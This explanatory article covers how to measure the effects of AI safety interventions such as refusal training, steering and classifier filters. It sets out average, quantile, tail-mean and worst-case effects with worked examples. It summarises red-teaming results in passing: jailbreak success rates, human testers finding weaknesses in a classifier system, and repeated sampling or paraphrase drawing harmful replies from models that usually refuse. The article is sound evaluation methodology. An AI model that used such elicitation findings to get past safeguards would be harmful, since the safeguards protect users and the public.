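# Average, tail and worst-case effects of safety interventions on AI models

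## What counts as the effect of a safety intervention?

A safety intervention is a deliberate change to an AI model, or to the software around it, meant to reduce harmful behaviour. Most of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which generate text in reply to a user's message (the prompt). Developers tend to summarise an intervention with a single figure, the average rate of harmful replies to a set of test prompts, measured before and after the change. That average can fall sharply even if the most dangerous prompts remain as dangerous as before, or a determined attacker still succeeds as often.

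### Four kinds of intervention

The most familiar safety intervention is refusal fine-tuning. A developer further trains a model that can already write, using examples of harmful requests being refused. If a user then asks how to word an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, the model should decline. Unlearning also involves further training, but it aims to remove knowledge. For example, a developer might want a model to stop reproducing a private person's medical details that appeared in its training text.

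Activation steering needs no training. It adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) describe the usual way to find this vector in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which is to average the activations at a chosen layer over safe examples and over unsafe ones, then subtract the safe average from the unsafe one. Adding the vector makes harmful output more likely, and subtracting it should make it less likely. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) reports that subtracting a vector lowered the rate of one unwanted type of response in several models. In several of them, the unwanted responses partly returned at higher steering strengths, so stronger steering does not reliably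 reduce harm, even on average.

A filter adds a second program alongside the model without changing the model itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a system in which one classifier checks incoming prompts and another checks the reply as it appears and can cut it off. The system was tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a forbidden request to get past a model's safeguards. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that judges each reply together with its prompt and flagged only 0.05% of production traffic.

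### Harm probability and the harm judge

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Above zero, the model can refuse a request on one run and comply with it on another.

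A harm judge must then decide whether a reply counts as harmful. The judge can be a person, a simple rule (such as checking for certain words) or, most often now, another language model with a scoring guide. For a given judge, every prompt has a harm probability, the chance that one sampled reply to it is harmful. Angell and colleagues call this query risk, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it elicitation probability. The judge labels each reply as harmful or not, but the harm probability can lie anywhere between zero and one, and it is often tiny without being zero.

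Angell and colleagues put 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five models that had gone through safety fine-tuning. With one greedy reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, the same model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. It had refused most of those requests in its greedy reply.

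*Leak@k* (2025) makes a similar criticism of unlearning tests, most of which use greedy decoding and so miss leaks that appear only under sampling. A single sampled token may be enough to cause a leak. In the paper's illustration, a model that happens to sample the first token of a sensitive fact then assigns much higher probability to the tokens that complete it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against testing at temperature zero to remove randomness unless the zero-temperature model is the one of interest. The setting can shift the average. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from one third to one across the questions. Its expected score is two thirds at normal temperature and three quarters at zero. The probability of harm likewise depends on both the model and its settings, so an evaluation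 at other settings measures a different probability.

The judge can distort the result as well. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. If the true rate of harmful replies is α, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (share of harmful replies the judge flags) × α + (share of harmless replies it flags by mistake) × (1 − α).

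Their example has two systems with the same true rate, 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each system. Suppose the two systems are one model before and after an intervention. If the judge flags 90% of harmful and 30% of harmless replies before, and 76% and 16% after, an evaluator will report a fall of 14 percentage points when the intervention had no true effect. This could happen with any intervention that changes the style of replies, since style often misleads judges. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges frequently marked a safe behaviour characteristic of Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare on other models.

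### The same prompts, with and without

Medicine and economics already have a vocabulary for effects. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) sets out the potential-outcomes framework, in which a patient has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without it. The drug's effect on that patient is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe both, because the patient either takes the drug or does not. The statistician Paul Holland named this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", and it is why trials compare groups of people.

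For a safety intervention the unit is a prompt, and its two potential outcomes are harm probabilities. Write D for the population of prompts under study:

Potential outcomes of prompt x: p₀(x) without the intervention, p₁(x) with it.

Average effect = E[p₁(x) − p₀(x)], for x drawn at random from D.

E is the mean over prompts. The formula subtracts harm before the intervention from harm after it, so a negative number means less harm. The difference inside the brackets is the effect for a single prompt, called the prompt-level effect.

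An evaluator can run the old and new versions of a model on the same prompt many times, because the old version still exists and has no memory of the last test. This lets the evaluator estimate both potential outcomes for every prompt. Medical treatments, by contrast, cannot be undone to obtain more independent samples, as Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Using the same prompts also makes the comparison more precise, since prompts that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other and much of the noise cancels in the subtraction. In Miller's example, where the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing removes a third of the variance in the estimated difference.

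Each harm probability is estimated from a finite number of replies, and the estimate is poor if harm is rare. The framework also usually assumes no interference, meaning that what happens to one unit doesn't affect another. Athey and Imbens give vaccination as the classic violation, because vaccinating one person also protects people nearby. The assumption is reasonable for a fixed list of prompts, each run in a fresh conversation. It is less reliable with real users, because someone who gets a refusal may rephrase and try again, in which case the intervention has changed which prompts the model receives.

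### Prompts, samples and attacks

An average effect combines several kinds of variation, starting with differences between prompts. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, which complied fully in 5.9% of replies. But on the 112 prompts about copyrighted material, the rate was 45.9%. If both figures rest on the same labels, those prompts account for nearly all of the compliance. Results also vary with the wording of a prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each of their requests 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst paraphrase raised the harm probability of Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to about one in five.

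Replies to a single prompt vary too. Larsen tested four models across 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the reply's label changed at least once between refusal, partial help and compliance. Not all of this variation comes from the model. Some labels changed even at temperature zero, partly because of small numerical differences in the hardware and partly because the judge was inconsistent. Two different judges agreed on only 89.1% of the replies that both had labelled.

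Wang separates these two components with the standard identity that total variance equals the variance between questions plus the average variance between samples from one question. The split matters for rare harms. Suppose the average harm probability is 1%. Every prompt might carry a 1% risk, or one prompt in a hundred might always produce harm while the others never do. An evaluator who takes one reply per prompt cannot tell these situations apart, because in both a randomly chosen prompt has a 1% chance of a harmful reply. Only repeated sampling from the same prompts can distinguish them.

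Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts through Meta's Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling settings. The average success rate of a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, even though the rates for individual prompts changed. As temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to yield a harmful reply, while for others the probability rose slightly from almost zero.

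The effect of an intervention also depends on the attack strategy, since the same forbidden request can be made plainly or inside any number of jailbreaks. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of targets (normally forbidden requests) on which an attack obtains a harmful reply. This rate depends partly on how the test is run. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%, but the first could pick the most promising of 392 replies per request while the second had only one. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old. A before-and-after test of an intervention therefore needs the same number of tries, the same settings and the same judge both times.

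A safeguard that succeeds against one collection of attacks may still fail against others. Sharma and colleagues measured a refusal rate of over 95% in an automated test with a fixed collection. Cunningham and colleagues later had human testers attack their own version of that earlier design, and the testers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 queries. A weakness counted as serious if one attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions, in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. The two results are compatible because the first is a rate over a fixed list of attacks, while the second is a count of the weaknesses people found by searching for them.

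### Average over what?

Every figure so far depends on a choice of prompts or attacks. An average effect needs a reference distribution, which is the stated population of prompts being averaged over (D in the notation above). Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population, which is what the evaluator wants to know about. That population might be a month of real traffic, the forbidden requests listed in a company's usage policy, or the output of a program that writes jailbreaks. The same filter can have a large average effect on the generated jailbreaks and almost none on real traffic, where hardly anyone asks for anything harmful. A worst-case figure doesn't need probabilities, but it still needs a stated set of inputs or attacks over which to take the maximum.

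Test sets often poorly represent the population they are supposed to cover. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps among 160 "harmful" prompts from a well-known jailbreak study. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that only one would clearly breach OpenAI's policy if the model complied. An intervention that reduced compliance with such prompts might mostly make the model less useful. Jones and colleagues raise a concern that applies even when the test prompts come from the right population. A test has hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a deployed model receives billions, and much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probability of harm, which a small sample can easily miss.

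Suppose the reference distribution is settled and the judge is perfect. The distribution consists of 1,000 equally common prompts: 490 never produce a harmful reply, 500 do so 1% of the time, and 10 do so half the time. The average probability of a harmful reply is therefore 1%. Two interventions are available.

| Prompts | Harm probability before | After intervention A | After intervention B |
|---|---|---|---|
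| 490 harmless | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 mild | 1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 worst | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Average over all 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Interventions A and B both halve the average harm, an average effect of −0.5 percentage points. Intervention A halves the risk on every prompt that had any. Intervention B eliminates the risk in the 500 mild cases and changes nothing else, so the ten worst prompts still get a harmful reply half the time.

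## How are average, quantile, tail and worst-case effects calculated?

Interventions A and B have the same average effect, but which is better on other measures depends on the measure used. A is better in the worst case, because it lowers the highest harm probability on any prompt from 50% to 25%, while B leaves it at 50%. B is better at the 95th percentile, where it lowers the harm probability from 1% to zero and A lowers it to 0.5%. All these measures are calculated from two lists of every prompt's harm probability, one from before the intervention and one from after, but they use different parts of the lists.

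### Definitions

To find a quantile, an evaluator sorts the prompts in the reference distribution from the lowest harm probability to the highest. The quantile Q(u) is the harm probability reached after a share u of the prompts. More exactly:

Q(u) = the smallest value y such that at least a share u of prompts has a harm probability of y or less.

Q(0.5) is the median and Q(0.95) is the 95th percentile. Write Q₀ for the quantiles before the intervention and Q₁ for the quantiles after it. The effect measures are then:

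Average effect = E[p₁(x)] − E[p₀(x)]

Quantile effect at u = Q₁(u) − Q₀(u)

Change in the share above a threshold c = P[p₁(x) > c] − P[p₀(x) > c]

Tail effect at fraction t = T₁(t) − T₀(t), where T(t) is the tail mean, the mean harm probability among the worst share t of prompts

Worst-case effect over a set S = (highest p₁(x) in S) − (highest p₀(x) in S)

P is the share of prompts that meet the condition in brackets. To measure a worst-case effect over attacks, the evaluator lets S be a set of attacks and replaces the harm probability with the attack success rate.

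The average effect here equals the one defined earlier, because the mean of the prompt-level differences is the difference between the two means. The same is not generally true of quantiles. Athey and Imbens point out, for example, that the median of the individual effects is generally not the difference between the two medians. They consider the difference in quantiles more natural for a policymaker who must give everyone the same treatment, since that choice should depend only on the two overall distributions. A developer who ships one version of a model to all its users is in a similar position. However, a quantile effect gives no information about any particular prompt, because the prompt at the 95th percentile may be a different one after the intervention.

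The share above a threshold is the easiest of these measures to explain to an outsider. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to measure behaviour that wastes computing power, such as extremely long replies. The researchers take one greedy reply per prompt, score its severity (for instance by counting tokens), and estimate the share of prompts whose reply reaches a chosen severity. They treat the result as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution built with the help of a second language model, and changing that model changes the estimated risk. They therefore present their figures as controlled comparisons between models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

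### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 equally common prompts fall into three groups. The intervention cuts the probability of harm to a tenth in the first two groups and doesn't change it in the third.

| Prompts | Harm probability before | Harm probability after | Share of all expected harm before | Share of all expected harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 mild | 0.01 | 0.001 | 25% | 8% |
| 90 moderate | 0.20 | 0.02 | 50% | 15% |
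| 10 worst | 0.90 | 0.90 | 25% | 77% |

If users send each prompt once, the model produces 36 harmful replies on average before the intervention: 9 from the mild group, 18 from the moderate group and 9 from the worst group. After the intervention, it produces 11.7 on average, and 9 of these still come from the ten prompts in the worst group.

| Measure | Before | After | Effect | Relative change |
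|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.036 | 0.0117 | −0.0243 | −67.5% |
| Median | 0.01 | 0.001 | −0.009 | −90% |
| 95th percentile | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.18 | −90% |
| Share of prompts above 0.05 | 10% | 1% | −9 points | −90% |
| Share of prompts above 0.50 | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Tail mean, worst 10% | 0.27 | 0.108 | −0.162 | −60% |
| Tail mean, worst 5% | 0.34 | 0.196 | −0.144 | −42% |
| Tail mean, worst 2% | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.09 | −16% |
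| Tail mean, worst 1% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is correct, so a developer could truthfully report anything from a 90% reduction to no reduction. Absolute and relative changes can also give different impressions. The tail mean of the worst 10% falls by 0.162, almost seven times as much as the average does, because harm was much more common among those prompts before the intervention. In relative terms, the tail mean falls by less than the average does.

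### Why the average can fall while the top quantiles stay put

The average effect is the sum of all the quantile effects, each weighted by the share of prompts it covers. In symbols:

Average effect = ∫ [Q₁(u) − Q₀(u)] du, for u from 0 to 1.

This is because picking a random prompt is equivalent to picking a random position u in the sorted list and reading off Q(u). The mean harm probability is therefore the mean of Q(u) over all positions, and subtracting the mean before the intervention from the mean after it gives the formula.

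In the example, the first 90% of positions have a quantile effect of −0.009, the next 9% have −0.18, and the last 1% have zero:

0.90 × (−0.009) + 0.09 × (−0.18) + 0.01 × 0 = −0.0081 − 0.0162 + 0 = −0.0243.

The ten worst prompts have a total weight of 0.01 in the average, and since no probability exceeds one, they can never add more than 0.01 to it. Eliminating all harm on them would have lowered the average by a further 0.009, about the same as the 0.0081 gained by moving 900 nearly harmless prompts from 0.01 to 0.001. A developer who tunes an intervention to lower the average can therefore gain about as much from the 900 mild prompts as from the ten worst, and the mild ones may be easier to change.

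Economists also compare quantiles to find effects that don't show up in the mean. Athey and Imbens cite works by Kjell Doksum and Erich Lehmann, both from 1974, as early studies of quantile effects, and illustrate the method with an experiment on a labour-market programme involving 445 people. Participants earned about $1,790 more on average than the control group. At the 10th percentile of earnings the difference was zero, since many people in both groups earned nothing. At the median it was about $1,040, and at the 90th percentile about $2,780. The last figure had a standard error of $1,970, far larger than the others. Effects far out in a distribution are hard to estimate because few observations fall there, and estimates for the worst prompts have the same problem.

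### Two formulas for the tail mean

The tail mean comes from finance, where its usual name is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Banks also call it expected shortfall. It answers the question of how large the average loss is in the worst 5% of cases, say. One way to write it is as an average of quantiles, a result that Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove for any distribution of losses with a finite mean. They write losses as negative numbers. With harm as a positive number, the formula becomes:

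T(t) = (1/t) × ∫ Q(u) du, for u from 1 − t to 1.

The tail effect is therefore the average of the quantile effects over the worst share t. If t is 100%, the tail covers every prompt and the tail effect is the average effect. As t shrinks towards zero, the tail mean rises towards the maximum. In the example, it reaches the maximum at t = 1%, because the ten worst prompts all have the same harm probability.

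Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, made a second form popular:

T(t) = the minimum over s of { s + E[max(p(x) − s, 0)] / t }.

Here s is a trial cut-off. The expectation is the average amount by which harm probabilities exceed s across all prompts, counting prompts below s as zero. For the worst 5% before the intervention, a cut-off of 0.10 gives 0.10 + 0.017/0.05 = 0.44, 0.20 gives 0.20 + 0.007/0.05 = 0.34, and 0.30 gives 0.30 + 0.006/0.05 = 0.42. The minimum is 0.34, which matches the table.

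The minimum falls at 0.20 because that is the 95th percentile. Raising s by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and lowers the second term by that amount times the share of prompts above s, divided by t. The total therefore falls as long as more than a share t of prompts lies above s, and it stops falling at the quantile. This means that minimizing the total gives both the tail mean and the quantile.

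With this form, nobody has to sort the prompts or know the quantile in advance. A developer can adjust the cut-off and the model together, which makes the tail mean practical as a training objective. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a language model with such an objective and gives the model the fraction as an input. Its tail is made up of the replies with the lowest reward, not the worst prompts. A small fraction focuses training on the poorest replies and should make the model more conservative, while a larger one includes more of the distribution and allows bolder answers. Outside AI, *Aggregated Intersection Bounds and Aggregated Minimax Values* (Semenova, 2023) uses the tail mean to bound a treatment's effect when some people's outcomes are not recorded.

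### Ties at the boundary

In the example, the correct tail mean of the worst 5% is 0.34, the average over 50 prompts made up of the ten worst and 40 of the 90 tied at 0.20. Many texts give a simpler definition, the average of everything at or above the 95th percentile, which works if no two prompts share the same harm probability. Here the 95th percentile is 0.20 and 100 prompts are at or above it, so the simpler definition averages the worst 10% and gives 0.27.

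Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, identify this mistake in the financial literature and correct it by subtracting the surplus cases. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes the correction as splitting the "atom" of probability at the quantile. Both formulas in the previous section handle ties automatically. Ties are likely to be common in safety testing, because an evaluator who takes ten replies per prompt can get only eleven different estimates of harm probability, and most prompts will tie at zero.

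Ties cause more trouble for quantiles. In the example, exactly 990 prompts have a harm probability of 0.20 or less, so the 99th percentile before the intervention is 0.20 under the definition above, but 0.90 under another common convention, the upper quantile. The quantile effect at the 99th percentile is then either −0.18 or zero, depending on the convention, which most reports omit. In such a case, the usual estimate keeps jumping between the two values however large the sample grows, as Acerbi and Tasche note, while the average over the worst share of the sample converges to the tail mean.

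The tail mean also changes gradually with the chosen fraction. The tail effect is zero for the worst 0.9% of prompts and about −0.016 for the worst 1.1%, whereas the quantile effect jumps from zero just above the 99th percentile to −0.18 just below it.

### What each measure misses

A quantile does not depend on how large the values beyond it are. The 95th percentile in the example would be the same whether the ten worst prompts had a harm probability of 0.21 or 1. Acerbi and Tasche explain that the quantile is the smallest loss among the worst 5% of cases, while the tail mean is the expected loss among them. They write that, "strange as it may sound", the most frequently asked question in financial risk management is about the smallest loss. The tail mean is never below the corresponding quantile, so a low tail mean guarantees a low quantile, but not the reverse.

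The share above a threshold has the same weakness, and it also depends on where the threshold is set. In the example, the share falls from 10% of prompts to 1% at a threshold of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.015 it does not change, even though harm falls tenfold on 99% of prompts, because the 90 moderate prompts only fall to 0.02 and the 900 mild ones were already below the threshold.

A tail mean avoids the abrupt jump, but it depends on the fraction chosen. In the example, the reduction ranges from 60% to none depending on that choice. An evaluator can lessen this problem by reporting several fractions. A tail mean can also hide differences within the tail, much as the average does for the whole set. In the worst 10%, the improvement on 90 moderate prompts hides the lack of improvement on the other ten.

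Tail means of probabilities also cannot exceed one, so models with high tail means can be hard to tell apart. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compared eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models, two of which were also under test, scored each reply for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, and *SHARP* combined the four scores into one number between zero and one. For ten of the eleven models, the mean of that number over the worst 5% of prompts lay between 0.96 and 1.00. *SHARP* therefore switched to a logarithmic scale, −log(1 − score), which has no practical ceiling and stretches out the differences near one. The paper describes the results as risk scores for comparing models, not as probabilities of real harm.

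On that scale Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher mean than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.46 against 0.45) but a lower tail mean (3.50 against 3.78), so the two measures rank them in opposite orders. The rankings of the eleven models otherwise agree, and models whose means lie within 10% of each other differ by at most about 13% in the tail. These results give little support for the claim by Abhishek and colleagues that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail. The average was a fairly good guide to the tail across models on these prompts. That may not hold for an intervention, which can affect responses to some prompts and not others, and the study did not compare any model before and after one.

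A maximum depends on the set searched. If the ten worst prompts are missing from the set, the maximum falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and the intervention looks ten times better in the worst case. A random sample of 100 prompts from the 1,000 has about a 35% chance of missing all ten. A wider search can also reveal a higher maximum, as the paraphrases of the xenophobia request did for Phi-4. The maximum also doesn't depend on how often a prompt is sent, so one that one user in a billion might send counts as much as one sent every hour.

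None of these measures distinguishes a mildly harmful reply from a catastrophic one unless the harm judge grades severity. Whether the judge does so affects which measure should guide a decision.

### Coherence

Financial researchers have tried to settle which summaries deserve to count as measures of risk. Philippe Artzner and three colleagues proposed a set of conditions in 1997 and 1999, and call a measure that satisfies all of them coherent. In terms of harm, the conditions are these:

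- If harm is at least as high on every prompt, the measure is at least as high.
- Adding the same amount of harm to every prompt raises the measure by that amount.
- Multiplying all harm by a positive number multiplies the measure by that number.
- The measure for two kinds of harm together is no greater than the sum of the measures for each kind alone. This is sub-additivity.

Quantiles fail the last condition. Acerbi and Tasche show this with two risky bonds that never default at the same time, and the same arithmetic applies to a language model. Suppose that 30 prompts out of 1,000 always produce instructions for fraud, another 30 always produce malicious software, and the rest are harmless. Each kind of harm affects only 3% of prompts, so its 95th percentile is 0. Together they affect 6%, so the 95th percentile for harm of either kind is 1. Two teams that each test one category would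 both report zero, even though the model always produces harmful output on 60 prompts.

The tail mean of the worst 5% does not have this problem. It is 30/50 = 0.6 for each kind alone and 1 for both together, which is less than 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The combined tail mean is never higher than the sum of the separate ones, so the teams can limit it by each keeping their own low.

Acerbi and Tasche do not call anything a risk measure if it violates sub-additivity. In safety testing, the case for this requirement is strong when separate teams cover separate harms and someone must add up the results. It is weaker for a single list of prompts with a single kind of harm, where the quantile's main fault is that it gives no information about the prompts beyond it. Coherence also leaves most of the choice open, because the plain average, the maximum and the tail mean at every fraction between them all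 satisfy the four conditions.

The conditions apply to the level of risk before and after an intervention, but not to the difference between them. If an intervention removed both kinds of harm in the example, the tail effect would be −0.6 for each kind separately and −1 for the two combined, although the separate effects sum to −1.2. Adding up tail effects across categories can therefore overstate the benefit. Average effects can be added without this error. Each category contributes −0.03 and the total is −0.06.

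### When no quantile gets worse

Sometimes the choice of measure affects only the size of the improvement and not its direction. The condition is first-order stochastic dominance. For harm, it holds when no quantile is higher after the intervention and at least one is lower:

Q₁(u) ≤ Q₀(u) for every u, with a strict inequality for some u.

An equivalent condition is that the share of prompts above a threshold falls for at least one threshold and rises for none. If it holds, the average, the tail mean at every fraction and the maximum over the reference distribution have not risen. Because the condition compares whole distributions, a particular prompt may still have become more dangerous if another became less dangerous and took its place in the ranking.

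Economists used stochastic dominance to compare risky choices from about 1969 and income distributions from 1970, according to the history in *A Toolkit for the Study of Treatment-Effect Discontinuities* (Baldi Antognini and Verme, 2026). The paper recommends plotting the change in the share above every possible threshold, which it calls the treatment effects curve. A safety intervention passes the test of dominance if its curve is never above zero and is below zero somewhere. In the 1,000-prompt example, the curve is at −90 percentage points for thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01, at zero between 0.01 and 0.02, at −9 points between 0.02 and 0.20, and at zero from there on. The intervention therefore passes even though the worst 1% of prompts gained nothing, because the test doesn't require the tail to improve as long as it gets no worse.

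The outcome distributions with and without a policy sometimes cross. Baldi Antognini and Verme cite Jobs First, a Connecticut welfare reform that raised earnings at the bottom of the distribution through work incentives and lowered them at the top through time limits and the withdrawal of benefits. This reversal was not visible in the mean effect. They also give cases where the distributions do not cross, such as a water-saving campaign that reduced consumption by both heavy and light users, though by different amounts. Each case therefore has to be checked for a crossing.

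In the worked example, they would cross if the intervention raised the ten worst prompts from 0.90 to 0.95 and had the same effect as before on the others. The average would still fall from 0.036 to 0.0122 (66%), the 95th percentile from 0.20 to 0.02, and the tail mean of the worst 10% from 0.27 to 0.113. The tail mean of the worst 1% and the maximum would both rise to 0.95.

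## Does a better worst case mean that no input got worse?

An intervention can lower the highest harm probability in a test set and still make some prompts more dangerous. Suppose a developer tests two modified versions of a model on a set of only two prompts, a request for a phishing email and a question about mixing medicines.

| Harm probability | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
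| Phishing request | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Medicine question | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Version 1 swaps the two harm probabilities. The sorted list stays the same, so the average, quantile, tail and worst-case effects are all zero, but the harm probability on the medicine question rises by 0.8. Version 2 has a lower average and a lower maximum than the original, and none of its quantiles is higher, so it passes the test of stochastic dominance, but the harm probability on the medicine question still rises by 0.4.

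A lower maximum does limit the harm probability of every prompt, including any that got worse. Under version 2, that limit is 0.5. But a lower maximum doesn't limit how many prompts got worse, and the developer can't use it to identify them.

### The change in a quantile and the quantile of the changes

A quantile effect compares two separately sorted lists. To find out how results changed on individual prompts, an evaluator has to calculate the effect on each prompt first, then take quantiles of those effects. In version 1, the prompt-level effects are −0.8 and +0.8, although no quantile changes.

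According to Athey and Imbens, the two calculations agree under perfect rank correlation, which means that every unit keeps its place in the ranking. For example, the most dangerous prompt before the intervention must still be the most dangerous one after it. A constant effect, such as a fall of 0.05 on every prompt, is a special case that they consider implausible in many settings.

Without the condition, the sorted list of harm probabilities can stay the same even though almost every prompt gets worse. Suppose 1,000 prompts have harm probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. An intervention raises each probability by 0.001, except the highest, which it lowers from 1 to 0.001. The sorted list is unchanged, but 999 prompts got worse. Each got only slightly worse because the average is also unchanged, so the 999 increases together must equal the one prompt's decrease.

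### What the two distributions reveal about individual changes

Although a medical trial never shows both outcomes for the same patient, the two overall distributions still put limits on the share of people who got worse. The limits are known as Makarov bounds, after a 1982 result. Lee (2023), in *Partial Identification and Inference for Conditional Distributions of Treatment Effects*, gives them for an effect of any size. For the share of prompts that got worse, they reduce to a comparison of the shares above a threshold:

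Share made worse ≥ the largest rise, at any threshold, in the share of prompts above it (or zero if there is no rise)

Share made worse ≤ 1 − the largest fall, at any threshold, in the share of prompts above it

If the share of prompts above 0.5 rises by 5 percentage points, at least 5% of prompts must have crossed that line upwards. A fall of 20 points means that at least 20% must have crossed it downwards, so at most 80% could have got worse.

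In the 1,000-prompt worked example of the previous section, the largest fall was 90 points and there was no rise. The distributions alone therefore imply that between 0% and 10% of prompts got worse. For version 1 above, where the distributions are identical, the bounds are 0% and 100%. Lee computes the bounds separately for groups with known characteristics and then averages them. The averaged bounds are narrower than those from the pooled data if the characteristics are related to the outcomes.

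A policy can improve the average outcome and still harm a minority. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, proposes measuring this harm as the average effect among the people the policy affects worst, for example the worst-affected tenth. This is a tail mean of the individual changes. Applied to prompts, it averages over those whose harm rose most, whatever their initial level of harm, unlike the tail effect defined earlier.

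His example uses normal distributions. In Kallus's version higher outcomes are better, so the signs are reversed here to measure harm. Each unit has a harm score before and after the change. Both scores follow a bell curve with a variance of one, and the correlation between them is ρ. The individual effects then also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(2 − 2ρ), and

mean effect in the worst-affected tenth = average effect + 1.75 × √(2 − 2ρ).

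The mean of the top tenth of a bell curve lies 1.75 standard deviations above its centre. Suppose the average effect is −0.5, a clear improvement.

| Correlation between harm before and after | Share made worse | Mean effect in the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 31% | +1.25 |
| 0 | 36% | +1.97 |
| −1 | 40% | +3.00 |

The two outcome distributions do not change from row to row. A trial of any size would produce the same data in all four cases, because it does not measure ρ. If we don't assume a joint bell curve, the uncertainty is wider still, and the Makarov bounds allow anywhere from 0% to 80% of units to have got worse.

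### Kallus's bound

Kallus gets around part of the problem with characteristics recorded before the treatment, such as age or education. A trial can estimate the average effect on people with the same recorded characteristics, called the conditional average treatment effect. He proves that these group averages give a bound. In terms of harm:

mean effect in the worst-affected tenth ≥ mean of the group averages over the tenth whose groups fared worst.

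The left side is the worst result over every possible tenth of the population. The right side covers only tenths that the recorded characteristics can pick out, so it can't be higher. It may understate the damage, because grouping by those characteristics can average some of it away.

For prompts, the characteristic could be the topic. Suppose a test set has ten topics of equal size, and an intervention lowers harm by an average of 0.02 in nine of them but raises it by an average of 0.03 in the tenth, medical advice. Across all prompts, harm falls by 0.015 on average. The bound shows that harm rose by an average of at least 0.03 in the worst-affected tenth of prompts. The true figure may be higher, because harm probably rose by more than the medical average on some medical prompts.

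How much higher depends on how much individual effects vary within the groups. Kallus shows that the gap is at most 1/(2t) times the average standard deviation of individual effects within groups, where t is the tail fraction. For the worst tenth, the gap is therefore at most five times that average. If the average standard deviation is 0.02 in this example, the worst-affected tenth got worse by between 0.03 and 0.13. Kallus notes that this limit is loose and gives tighter ones that take more computation.

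Kallus tests the method on a large French experiment in counselling for unemployed people. He considers a hypothetical switch from counselling run by private agencies to counselling run by a public agency. The switch would raise the share of people who find work within six months by 1.22 percentage points on average, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. He also finds, at 90% confidence, a group of about 56% of the population for whom the average effect is negative, although a policymaker who saw only the overall average might reasonably call the switch neutral or mildly good.

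He could detect the group only by using a long list of characteristics, including work history, salary target, region and reason for unemployment. When he used just four (age, leaving school early, African national origin and living in the Paris region), the method detected no significant risk. A bound of this kind can therefore show that some people were made worse off, but a finding of no significant risk may only mean that the evaluator recorded the wrong characteristics.

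The French case also resembles a safety test in which an evaluator takes one reply per prompt and labels it harmful or harmless. Both have only two possible outcomes, so the average determines the whole distribution of outcomes, and comparing distributions adds nothing to comparing averages.

### Does it matter which prompts got worse?

Some economists think that policymakers should compare only the two overall distributions. Kallus quotes Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge, who write that the choice should be "governed by preferences of the policymaker over these distributions". On this view, version 1 of the model is exactly as good as the original, because the same amounts of harm occur with the same probabilities and only the prompts that lead to them differ.

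Kallus replies that this treats the policymaker as choosing between two lotteries that each draw a person's outcome at random. He argues that if the concern is fairness, the people who are harmed matter, not the policymaker's preferences over lotteries. Athey and Imbens, who otherwise favour comparing the distributions, accept that individual effects are sometimes the main interest, for example in legal settings.

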